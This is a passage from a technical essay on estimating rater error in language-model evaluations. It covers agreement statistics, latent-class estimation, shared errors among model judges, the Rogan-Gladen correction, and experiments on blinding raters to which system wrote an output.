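A common way to infer more about correctness from agreement is to assume that the raters' errors are independent given the true label. On a wrong output, A's mistake then doesn't change the probability of B's, and both raters pass the output with probability φ_A × φ_B. This is a strong assumption, but it still leaves much about correctness undetermined.

To simplify the running example, suppose the 20 disagreements split ten each way and A and B have the same two rates. Each row below then gives exactly the same expected result: 170 answers that both pass, 20 disagreements and 10 answers that both fail.

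| Answers that are truly correct | Correct answers failed (θ) | Wrong answers passed (φ) | All labels that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 30% | 6% |
| 95% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 5.3% |

In the first row, the raters miss half of the wrong answers. In the last row, they miss hardly any, and most of the answers they both mark incorrect are incorrect. The table of counts is identical in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them using kappa, which is 0.444 in each, or any other statistic calculated from those counts.

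Raters of equal skill can also have very different kappas, as the prevalence paradox showed. The error model gives the reason. If two raters have the same rates and independent errors, then

kappa = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*² / (*q*(1 − *q*))

where *p* is the share of outputs that are truly correct and *q* is the share that each rater passes. Even if the raters' error rates stay the same, kappa changes with *p*. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of methods for medical data, concluded from this dependence on prevalence that estimating the error rates directly is better than analysing agreement, when it is feasible.

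### How many raters it takes

Whether it is feasible is partly a matter of counting. Two raters judging one system involve five unknowns: the system's true share of correct outputs and two error rates for each rater. Their table has four counts, but once the total is fixed only three can vary freely. Three numbers cannot determine five. Walter and Irwig give the general count for any number of raters:

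| Raters | Unknowns | Counts free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

The usual design, with two raters and one system, has too few raters to estimate every error rate from the labels alone. Adding a third rater makes this possible if the raters' errors are independent.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for estimating raters' error rates when the true labels are unknown. The method starts with a provisional true label for each item, such as the majority's choice, and measures each rater's error rates against those labels. It then uses the rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for each item. A "fail" from a rater who seldom fails correct answers counts for more than one from a rater who often does. The method re-estimates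 the error rates from these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

Walter and Irwig applied this kind of estimation to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers had examined the X-rays for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The first and third readers gave the same label to 96% of the men, yet Walter and Irwig estimated that these two readers missed 24% and 25% of the true cases, and that the second missed 36%. The readers could agree so often and still miss so many cases because only about 5% of the men had the condition. The estimated miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Measuring each reader against the majority would have given lower miss rates of 15%, 16% and 25%, because a case that two readers missed would have counted as healthy.

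Asking one rater three times could in principle replace asking three raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proves that three is also the minimum number of repeated judgements, again if they are independent given the truth. A rater who misreads an answer once will probably misread it again, so repeated judgements from the same rater are unlikely to meet this condition.

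The proof also addresses an ambiguity in all of these methods. The data fit equally well if every true label is reversed and the raters are nearly always wrong. Investigators choose between the two solutions by assuming that φ + θ is below 1, meaning that raters do better than chance. This assumption is safe enough for raters who have read the rule.

### Two raters and two systems

A team with only two raters has another option if it evaluates two systems. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, considered two medical tests applied to two populations, with a disease rare in one and common in the other. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns to estimate, four error rates and two prevalences. Each population's table supplies three numbers, so there are also six numbers to estimate them from.

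Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of those tested in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium were infected, and that one test missed 3.4% of infections and the other 3.1%. Another study, which had applied both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3% respectively, close to the estimates made without any confirmed cases.

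The method carries over to language models by treating each system's outputs as a population. Blinding makes the key assumption more plausible, since raters who do not know the source cannot be more lenient towards a name. Take the stronger and weaker models from the previous section, whose tables were 170, 12, 8, 10 and 90, 12, 8, 90. Both raters passed 40 percentage points more of the stronger model's answers, so for each rater

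*J* × (true gap between the models) = 0.40.

For each model, the rate at which both raters pass an answer exceeds the product of their separate pass rates by *p*(1 − *p*)*J*_A*J*_B, which gives one more equation. The excess is 0.85 − 0.91 × 0.89 = 0.040 for the stronger model and 0.45 − 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.200 for the weaker one. Solving the equations gives 94.7% correct answers for the stronger model and 50.0% for the weaker one. Rater A passes 6.3% of wrong answers and fails 4.3% of correct ones, while rater B passes 4.3% of wrong answers and fails 6.3% of correct ones.

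These precise-looking estimates contradict the audit in the running example. Hui and Walter's method estimates that about 11 of the stronger model's 200 answers are wrong, but the audit found 25 wrong and 87.5% correct. The discrepancy can't be detected from the two tables alone, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly even when the assumptions are false.

The method could have gone wrong because the raters missed the same mistakes, or because the stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, which would make φ differ between the models despite blinding. Walter and Irwig describe a similar problem in medicine. Where a parasitic disease is common, infections also tend to be heavier and a test misses fewer of them, so error rates change with prevalence. The method also needs the two systems to differ clearly in accuracy. If they are equally good, the equations have no unique solution,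 so the method helps least with the close comparisons that evaluators often care about.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on two machine-learning classifiers for breast tumours. The method estimated the prevalence at 0.819 in one population, where the true figure was 0.635, and at 0.035 in the other, where it was 0.122. The two classifiers were trained on the same data, so they were likely to share errors.

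### What shared errors do

A shared error is a mistake that all raters make on the same output. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 30 of those rest on a plausible but invented source that every rater accepts. If three raters make no other mistakes, they agree on all 1,000 answers and kappa is 1. The method of Dawid and Skene would estimate that every rater is perfect and that 93% of the answers are correct. In fact, 90% of the answers are correct, and each rater passes 30% of the wrong ones. Adding more raters who make only the same mistakes would not change kappa or these estimates.

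Walter and Irwig expect errors to be positively correlated in practice, because clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients and because some patients are hard for anyone to classify. This correlation raises agreement. A method that assumes independent errors counts the extra agreement as accuracy, so it underestimates the error rates. It can also make the wrong rater look least accurate. The second of the three X-ray readers seemed to be the worst, but Walter and Irwig note that the figures are also consistent with correlated errors by the other two.

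Recent experiments have measured shared errors among model judges, which are language models used as raters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses on items with trusted answers. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert such a correlation ρ into an effective number of judges:

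*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten weaker judges, with a correlation of 0.21, is equivalent to 3.5. This number describes how much information the panel adds to an average. It does not mean that three or four of the judges could replace all ten.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Human raters may share fewer mistakes than models trained on overlapping data. But two people with the same training who read the same ambiguous sentence in a rule can also make the same mistakes, so their independence needs evidence too.

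The labels offer little evidence of whether the raters' errors are independent. With two or three raters, a model that assumes independence leaves no degrees of freedom for testing its fit. Four raters leave six, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may have low power. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, likewise showed that such tests have trouble detecting violations. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Albert and Dodd identified a deeper difficulty in 2004. Different assumptions about how errors are correlated give different error rates, yet the data can hardly ever show which assumption is right. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derived explicit formulas for three tests, says the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence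 fails.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among texts with similar measured features, such as length, style or difficulty. If all raters find long answers hard, their method can allow for it. They also recommend using labels from different model families, with randomly chosen prompts, to make the remaining errors less alike. This approach is an improvement when the measured features capture the cause of shared errors, but they are unlikely to capture an invented source that looks exactly like a genuine one.

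### What errors do to a comparison

Many evaluations aim to compare systems, and a comparison can be right even when rating errors make the individual scores wrong. Kahan and colleagues showed that if the error rates are the same for both systems, the errors shrink the true gap between them but don't change their ranking. The number of outputs needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Error rates of 15% in each direction shrink the gap to 70% of its true size, which about doubles the number of outputs needed.

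When systems make few mistakes, rater error distorts the ratio of their error rates more than the difference between them. Suppose one system is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%, and raters misjudge 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones. The raters will fail 9.5% of the first system's outputs and 14% of the second's. The first system makes half as many mistakes as the second, but it appears to make about two-thirds as many because raters wrongly fail correct outputs from both.

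Differential error, meaning misclassification whose rate depends on which system produced the output, is worse because it can reverse a gap as well as create one. If raters pass a share φ₁ of the first system's wrong outputs and φ₂ of the second's, with the same θ for both, the apparent gap is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(1 − φ₂ − θ) + (1 − *p*₁)(φ₁ − φ₂).

The first term is the true gap after shrinkage. The second is an artefact that remains even when the systems are equally accurate. Suppose one system is 90% correct and raters pass 10% of its mistakes, which are blatant. Another is 87% correct, but its mistakes are subtle and raters pass half of them. If raters never fail a correct answer, the systems score 91% and 93.5%, so the worse system scores 2.5 points higher. The raters could still agree perfectly, since both may pass the same mistakes.

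The artefact cannot exceed the share of outputs that are wrong, so it is small in percentage points when systems are very accurate. But the true gaps between such systems are usually small too, so the artefact can still be large relative to them.

Shared errors also make a comparison look more certain than it is if the analyst counts every label as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges' votes to compare two sets of responses on repeated samples of 100 items. In up to 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when all 1,000 votes were counted separately but not when each item was counted once. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with two human raters, and analysts can avoid it by treating each output, rather than each label, as one observation.

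### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, simple algebra removes their effect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening. If *q* is the share of outputs that the procedure passes, the true share of correct outputs is

*p* = (*q* − φ) / (1 − φ − θ).

In the running example, 90% of the answers have a final label of pass, φ is 24% and θ is 0.57%. The correction gives (0.90 − 0.24) / 0.754, or 87.5%, which the audit had already found. The correction is useful when a team measures error rates on a small, carefully checked sample and applies them to a much larger set of unchecked outputs.

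Recent work on language models mostly uses it this way, to correct model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the raw score is too high for systems whose true accuracy is below φ / (φ + θ) and too low for those above it. Raters with equal error rates therefore underrate any system that is more than half correct. If both rates are 5%, a 95% correct system scores 90.5%. In the running example the threshold is about 98%, so nearly every system would score too high.

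Lee and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the error rates. Ignoring small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²φ(1 − φ)/*m*₀ + *p*²θ(1 − θ)/*m*₁] / (1 − φ − θ)²

where *n* is the number of outputs scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the checked sample. Suppose A and B's procedure passes 90% of 5,000 new answers, and the error rates come from the audited 200. The raw score has a 95% interval of less than one point either way, but it is centred on the wrong value. The corrected score has an interval of about 3.3 points either way around 87.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from having only 25 wrong answers in the audit, so scoring more outputs would hardly help.

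Using human labels to correct a model judge can give a less precise estimate than using the labels directly. This was true of all seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous responses. On an easier benchmark, one judge was accurate enough that correcting it gave the more precise estimate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model judge that decided whether pairs of reviewers had made similar criticisms of a scientific paper. The judge recognised 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of dissimilar ones. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw similarity rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a rate of 20% unchanged. The correction did not change the study's conclusions, and the paper also reports the raw figures, so readers can see how much depends on it.

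The correction can also give meaningless results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. Reweighting a count of zero cannot recover them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited recommendations for items that may not exist. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study sensibly kept the raw rates as its main result.

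Comparing two systems raises a further problem, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5, but one model judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

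Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each system and reporting the difference before trusting a shared correction. This directly checks for differential error and would be just as useful for human raters, but it needs enough data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested whether its judge treated recommendations differently when they came from a model made by the same company. The overall bias was −0.041 for that model and −0.039 for the others, which is almost the same. On one catalogue it was −0.071 against zero, but that comparison had only 14 items. An average bias can also hide larger errors, since the judge's 8 false positives partly cancelled its 16 false negatives.

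*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the correction with newer estimators, including a refinement of prediction-powered inference. The basic form of that method adds to the raw score the average difference between trusted labels and judge labels in the checked sample. It does not divide by *J*, so a poor judge distorts the estimate less. The checked sample must come from the system being evaluated, so each system needs its own. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the refined version put the right model ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

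All these corrections depend on where the trusted labels come from. Lee and colleagues assume that a fixed procedure has resolved any disagreement between human raters, and then treat the human labels as the truth. If the two raters who produced those labels misjudge the same kinds of output, the correction estimates how they would have labelled every output, including their shared mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires a label audit, which checks final labels against the written rule, ideally with more time or better evidence than the raters had.

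The audit may not need to cover every case. According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd later found that true labels for even a small percentage of cases make the estimated error rates insensitive to assumptions about how errors are correlated. Estimates from a small audit can still be imprecise, however. If the six wrong answers that passed in the running example were all among the 170 that both raters passed, an auditor who rechecked 50 of those 170 at random would expect to find about two of the six.

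## Experiments on hiding which system wrote the output

Blinding is worth doing only if knowing the source changes how raters label outputs. The most direct test is to have some assessors judge cases with the source hidden and others judge the same cases knowing it. Medical researchers have run this test far more often than people who evaluate language models, so the best evidence comes from trials of drugs and operations.

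### The same patients, judged with and without blinding

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and an odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. The team divided each trial's unblinded odds ratio by its blinded one, and the pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Odds ratios from assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment were therefore 36% lower on average, which exaggerated the treatment's benefit.

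In the median trial, relabelling only 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and blinded assessors find 20 failures among the treated and 30 among the controls. The odds ratio is (20/80) / (30/70), or 0.58. If unblinded assessors count six of the 20 treated failures as successes, which is 3% of all the patients, the odds ratio falls to 0.38. The second odds ratio is 0.65 times the first, almost the pooled figure. The difference in failure rates grows from 10 percentage points to 16, yet the two sets of assessors agree on 97% of the patients.

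Real assessors agreed less than that. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same label to a median of 78% of patients, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues call a high rate. Most of the disagreements must have cancelled out, leaving a small surplus in one direction that caused the bias. Observed agreement doesn't take the direction of disagreements into account, so it cannot show whether there is such a surplus.

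Unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded assessors towards both groups, but about twice as lenient towards patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 421 failures among treated patients where blinded assessors recorded 649 (35% fewer), and 563 among controls where blinded assessors recorded 686 (18% fewer). If the blinded labels are more accurate, this is differential error, which can make equally good systems look different.

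Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using 0.64 to correct other trials, because assessors differ in what they hope to find. One trial of an eye infection compared an experimental pill with an established intravenous version of the same drug. In that trial, the ratio was strongly in the opposite direction, probably because the unblinded assessors favoured the established version. Raters of language models may likewise favour a familiar system over a new one, so investigators can't assume they know the direction of the bias.

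Later studies of the same kind found similar results. Hróbjartsson's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* reported that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68% for outcomes on a rating scale. An enlarged analysis of both kinds of outcome, with searches up to 2024, included 66 trials and 9,451 patients. Its main estimate, from 43 of those trials, was 0.71 (interval 0.55 to 0.92).

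These comparisons are imperfect because the blinded and unblinded assessors often differed in more than whether they knew the patients' treatment. In one trial of a cosmetic filler, unblinded clinicians inspected the patients' faces while blinded evaluators looked at photographs. A photograph might hide some failures or suggest others, but this would bias the comparison only if it happened more in one treatment group than the other. The 2012 results did not clearly depend on such differences between assessors.

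### Why a comparison of different trials found no effect

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different answer in a larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (MetaBLIND). They compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials of one question. To study the blinding of assessors, they used 397 trials with subjective outcomes. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), so on average the unblinded trials did not exaggerate the treatment effect. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes, 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective, which was not a clear trend.

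Trials that differ in blinding usually differ in other ways. Those with blinded assessors had three times the odds of properly concealing which treatment the next patient would receive, and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Poor methods would normally add to the apparent effect of missing blinding, and adjusting for these two differences changed little. Other differences could still hide a real effect. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that loosely controlled trials may be less likely both to use blinding and to show a large benefit, in which case the smaller benefit would offset the unblinded assessors' exaggeration.

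The study could also have missed an effect because of how it sorted and selected trials. The researchers usually had to infer from a publication who had been blinded, and misclassified trials make the two groups look more alike. They could use only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. Reviewers may be more willing to pool the two kinds when their results agree, which would over-represent cases where blinding mattered least.

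The results from the 21 trials and MetaBLIND conflict less than their averages suggest. Their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a modest exaggeration would be compatible with both. Trials with two sets of assessors are unusual, and their investigators may have expected bias. The comparison within trials is still much better evidence on the narrow question of whether knowing the source changes labels, but MetaBLIND is a reason to doubt that the typical effect is as large as 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their own result and still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

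### The same text under different names

Investigators can show everyone the same text and change only the name attached to it. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asking online workers to choose between a human text and an AI text. The texts were rephrased encyclopaedia paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive arguments. Some workers saw no source labels, some saw true ones, and some saw swapped ones, with the AI text under the heading "Human Generated". The three experiments produced 16,200 judgements.

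Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran the same three conditions with 556 people and 13 language models as judges. The judges chose which of two passages better matched a literary style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. One passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a single anecdote in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the other. For both studies, the table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI text, and the last column gives the difference between true and swapped labels.

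| Judges and task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 33.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 | 37.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 | 32.1 |
| Haverals and Martin, people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| Haverals and Martin, models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |

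People slightly favoured the AI text in every task when they saw no labels. With true labels, they preferred the human text in all three of the 2024 tasks. In the literary experiment, the label also changed the reasons that people and models gave, and they praised a feature under one name but criticised it under the other.

Source labels shifted the models' judgements two and a half times as much as people's on the same passages. To check whether Queneau's fame was responsible, Haverals and Martin gave the models plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and also tried crediting the AI text to "an award-winning AI". The bias was about the same each time. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the labels shifted their judgements by 25.8 points. A team that replaces human raters with model judges therefore still needs to hide the source.

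Model judges' verdicts also change when outputs carry the names of particular companies' models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post for each of ten titles and then judge all thirty posts. Claude chose its own post as best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini chose its own 45.3% of the time without labels but only 11.3% with true ones. False labels changed votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten titles, but the smaller change in ratings suggests that scoring each output separately reduces the effect of labels.

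A judge that favours its own output could be responding to the label, to a familiar style or to better work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in style by having ten models each pick sets of 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 fixed sentences. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and sets labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of which model had picked them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "your own selection".

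Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own sets. This analysis adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. Hiding the labels was enough to prevent an overall self-preference in this task, but it may not be enough for ordinary prose, where judges could recognise their own writing style. The task was designed to remove that cue.

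### Taste and correctness

Most of these experiments asked for preferences or for ratings of style, where no answer is wrong. There is less evidence about how a label naming the source affects raters who apply a written rule for correctness, which leaves them less freedom. The closest experiment with people is *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), which asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The wording of the comments stayed the same, but different groups were told that the author was a human, an AI or a mixture of the two, or were told nothing about the author.

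On a five-point scale, people who saw no label gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40. The label "AI" raised the average only to 2.53, but it was 3.35 when people were told that a human had written the comments and 3.37 when they were told that a human had written them with AI help. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and hardly varied with the label. The gap between sound and fallacious comments therefore shrank from about 1.4 points to 0.5 when people were told that the author was human.

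The human label seems to raise φ, the share of wrong outputs that raters pass, and to leave θ, the share of correct outputs that they fail, almost unchanged. People also spent about three minutes less on the task when the label credited a human, alone or with AI help, so they may have checked less. They were not trained raters, and they had a short introduction to fallacies instead of a detailed rule. A stricter procedure might have reduced the effect.

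Nahar and colleagues tested three models on the same comments (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and all three gave much the same ratings under every label. Models judging literary style, by contrast, swung by 34 points. The two experiments differed in both subject and format, since models rated one comment at a time for logic but chose between two passages for style. Format alone cannot explain the difference, because the judges in the story-ingredient experiment also rated one set at a time and still followed the label. Model judges thus appear more resistant to labels when a question has a definite answer, but one set of fallacies is not enough to establish this.

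*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between blinded and unblinded assessments. Five doctors rated 75 AI answers to real clinical problems knowing the source, and later rated another 75 without knowing it. The median score was 4 out of 5 both times (*p* = 0.90). This is weak evidence that blinding is unnecessary. The team calculated that the study could reliably detect a difference of about half a point, or a quarter of a point if scores varied less, but the calculation assumed matched pairs of ratings, and no clinical problem appeared in both stages.

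The two stages also differed in ways other than blinding. In the unblinded stage, the doctors themselves questioned the models, using up to ten prompts per problem, and rated the unedited results. In the blinded stage, researchers obtained the answers and gave them a similar layout, length and style. If doctors distrust AI but like answers they obtained themselves, the two effects could cancel out.

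The study measured doctors' satisfaction, which had little relation to accuracy here. About 65% of the references from one model, GPT-o1, did not exist, yet the doctors were no less satisfied with its answers. The study makes a large change in satisfaction unlikely under these combined conditions, but it cannot exclude a shift in 3% of pass-or-fail labels, and a shift that small was enough to bias the median medical trial.

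None of the experiments with people described so far compared one model's name with another's. Raters in most evaluations already know that every output comes from an AI, so blinding hides only which AI wrote it. An experiment to measure the effect of a model's name could borrow from *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), in which a language model judges whether a user's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. The answer is known to be right or wrong, the wrong answer to each question is always the same, and only the description of the user changes. If human raters judged such answers under a written rule, with model names in place of the user descriptions, investigators could measure φ and θ separately for each name.

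### Whether raters stay blind

Raters may recognise a source from its style even after investigators have removed its name. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three evaluators compare answers from doctors and from ChatGPT 3.5 to 70 questions about medicines that clinicians had sent to an advice centre at Hannover Medical School. The team deleted revealing phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and showed each pair in random order as A and B. The evaluators still identified ChatGPT's answer in 98.6%, 100% and 100% of the pairs. Length alone was a strong clue, with a median of 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the doctors. The team concedes that its evaluators were in effect unblinded.

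Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943 for which answer was better, with the evaluators choosing the doctors' answer at least 97% of the time, but only 0.486 for whether an answer contained a factual error. Three evaluators who all recognised the source and trusted doctors more would agree almost perfectly about which answer was better, whatever the answers contained. The doctors' answers may well have been better, since the most experienced evaluator found errors in 17% of them and in 56% of ChatGPT's. But the high alpha is weak evidence of this, because a shared prejudice would also produce it.

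Zhu and colleagues asked their unlabelled group to guess which text was human. The workers were wrong 49.9% of the time for rephrasing, 43.1% for summaries and 50.1% for persuasion, little better than chance. The models were instructed to match the length of the human texts, and the workers were not specialists. A team cannot infer from either study how well its own raters will be blinded, so it has to test them.

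The usual measure is the Bang index, which Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004 for clinical trials. After judging, each rater guesses the source or answers "don't know". For outputs from one source, the index is

(right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers.

If raters make 60 right guesses and 20 wrong ones and answer "don't know" 20 times, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. The index is 1 if every answer is a right guess, −1 if every answer is a wrong guess, and 0 on average if raters guess at random. If the 100 answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.24 to 0.56. The interval should be wider when one or two raters supply all the answers, because a rater who has learned to spot a style will keep spotting it.

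The index for Hannover is 0.97 for one evaluator and 1 for the other two. For the online workers, it is about 0 for rephrasing and persuasion and 0.14 for summaries. Investigators should calculate it separately for each source. A rater who attributes every output to model X scores 1 on X's outputs and −1 on Y's without recognising either model. With more than two sources, random guesses are usually wrong, so the expected value of the index falls below 0. Dividing the number of wrong guesses by the number of other sources brings it back to 0.

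The index also gives a rough estimate of how much bias remains after blinding. In the earlier example of two equally accurate systems, raters who were lenient to the one they admired created a false gap of 4 points. If the index is 0.40 for the wrong answers of both systems, imperfect blinding leaves 40% of that gap, or 1.6 points, because wrong guesses cancel out some of the right ones. This assumes that a guess influences a rater as much as a printed name would, though an uncertain guess probably has less influence.

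Raters can also guess the system from the quality of its answers, so a high index does not prove that identity has leaked. In a hypothetical comparison, system X is correct 90% of the time and system Y 60%. The raters know X's reputation, judge every answer perfectly and notice nothing about style. They guess "X" for each correct answer and "Y" for each wrong one. Among 100 answers from X they guess right 90 times, for an index of 0.80. Among 100 from Y they guess right 40 times, for an index of −0.20. The average index is 0.30, which equals the difference in accuracy between the systems, even though the raters' labels contain no bias. The same problem arises in drug trials when patients recover and conclude that they must have received the drug.

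Investigators can partly separate the two explanations by calculating the index separately for correct and wrong outputs. In the example, the raters guess "X" for every correct answer, so the index among correct answers is 1 for X and −1 for Y, which average to 0. An average well above 0 would suggest that raters are using style or some other clue. Investigators should sort the outputs using labels from a separate audit, since raters who recognise a source may have let it affect their own labels. Asking raters why they made each guess also helps, although they may not know.

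In the Hannover results, one evaluator preferred ChatGPT's answer in two of the 70 pairs but correctly identified which answer was ChatGPT's in all 70. In at least those two pairs, the evaluator was not simply attributing the answer they liked less to ChatGPT.

### Disguising an output without changing it

When raters can recognise a system by its style, researchers can make the outputs look more alike. Giving them all the same font and layout takes little effort and does no harm if the rule concerns only correctness. If the rule also covers clarity, however, removing a system's headings and lists removes part of what the raters should judge.

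Length is harder to equalise. Zhu and colleagues asked every model for answers of similar length. This leaves the outputs unedited, but the study then measures how the models perform under a length limit. Shortening the answers afterwards could reverse the correct label. For example, an editor who cuts a 186-word answer to 77 words may remove a false claim or a warning that the rule requires.

Paraphrasing carries the same risk and is harder to check. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared AI translations written for easy reading, which kept less of the original's content, with versions that researchers had revised to stay closer to it. The 306 participants could see the original. They rated the revised versions higher for simple stories, but their ratings showed no reliable difference for complex prose. If raters can miss lost content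 with the original in front of them, they are unlikely to notice when a paraphrase drops an important qualification from an output they have never seen. A paraphrasing model might also correct a mistake, which would give the original system credit for an answer it did not write.

Paraphrasing may not hide the source either. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, every model used the same fixed sentences, so the outputs differed only in which sentences were chosen. A simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, which is a Bang index of 0.45 after adjusting for ten sources. Human raters might do worse than a classifier, but the choice of content can identify a model even when the wording gives no clue.

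Disguise can work if investigators check how it affects the judgements. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study that digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures so that surgeons could not see which type of implant a patient had. The alteration made the surgeons' ratings of quality no less reliable and no harder to make. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), an evaluation of simultaneous interpreting, disguised machine outputs without changing their wording. It replaced system names with numbers and mixed five machine outputs for each speech with transcripts of five human interpreters, so that raters could not treat the machine outputs as a separate set.

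Raters in that study had originally scored the human interpreters mainly from audio, so switching to transcripts could itself have altered the scores. The team compared scores for the same 20 performances in both formats. Scores for language quality were virtually unchanged, and scores for meaning were close.

A team that paraphrases or shortens model outputs can check whether this changes the labels by having raters label a sample in both the original and the altered form. It should count changed labels separately for each system, because a paraphrase that repairs one system's mistakes more often than another's creates a new differential error. The sample has to be large, because even if none of 100 labels changes, the true rate could still be about 3%, as large as the share of changed labels that biased the median medical trial.

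## Experiments on how the rule is written

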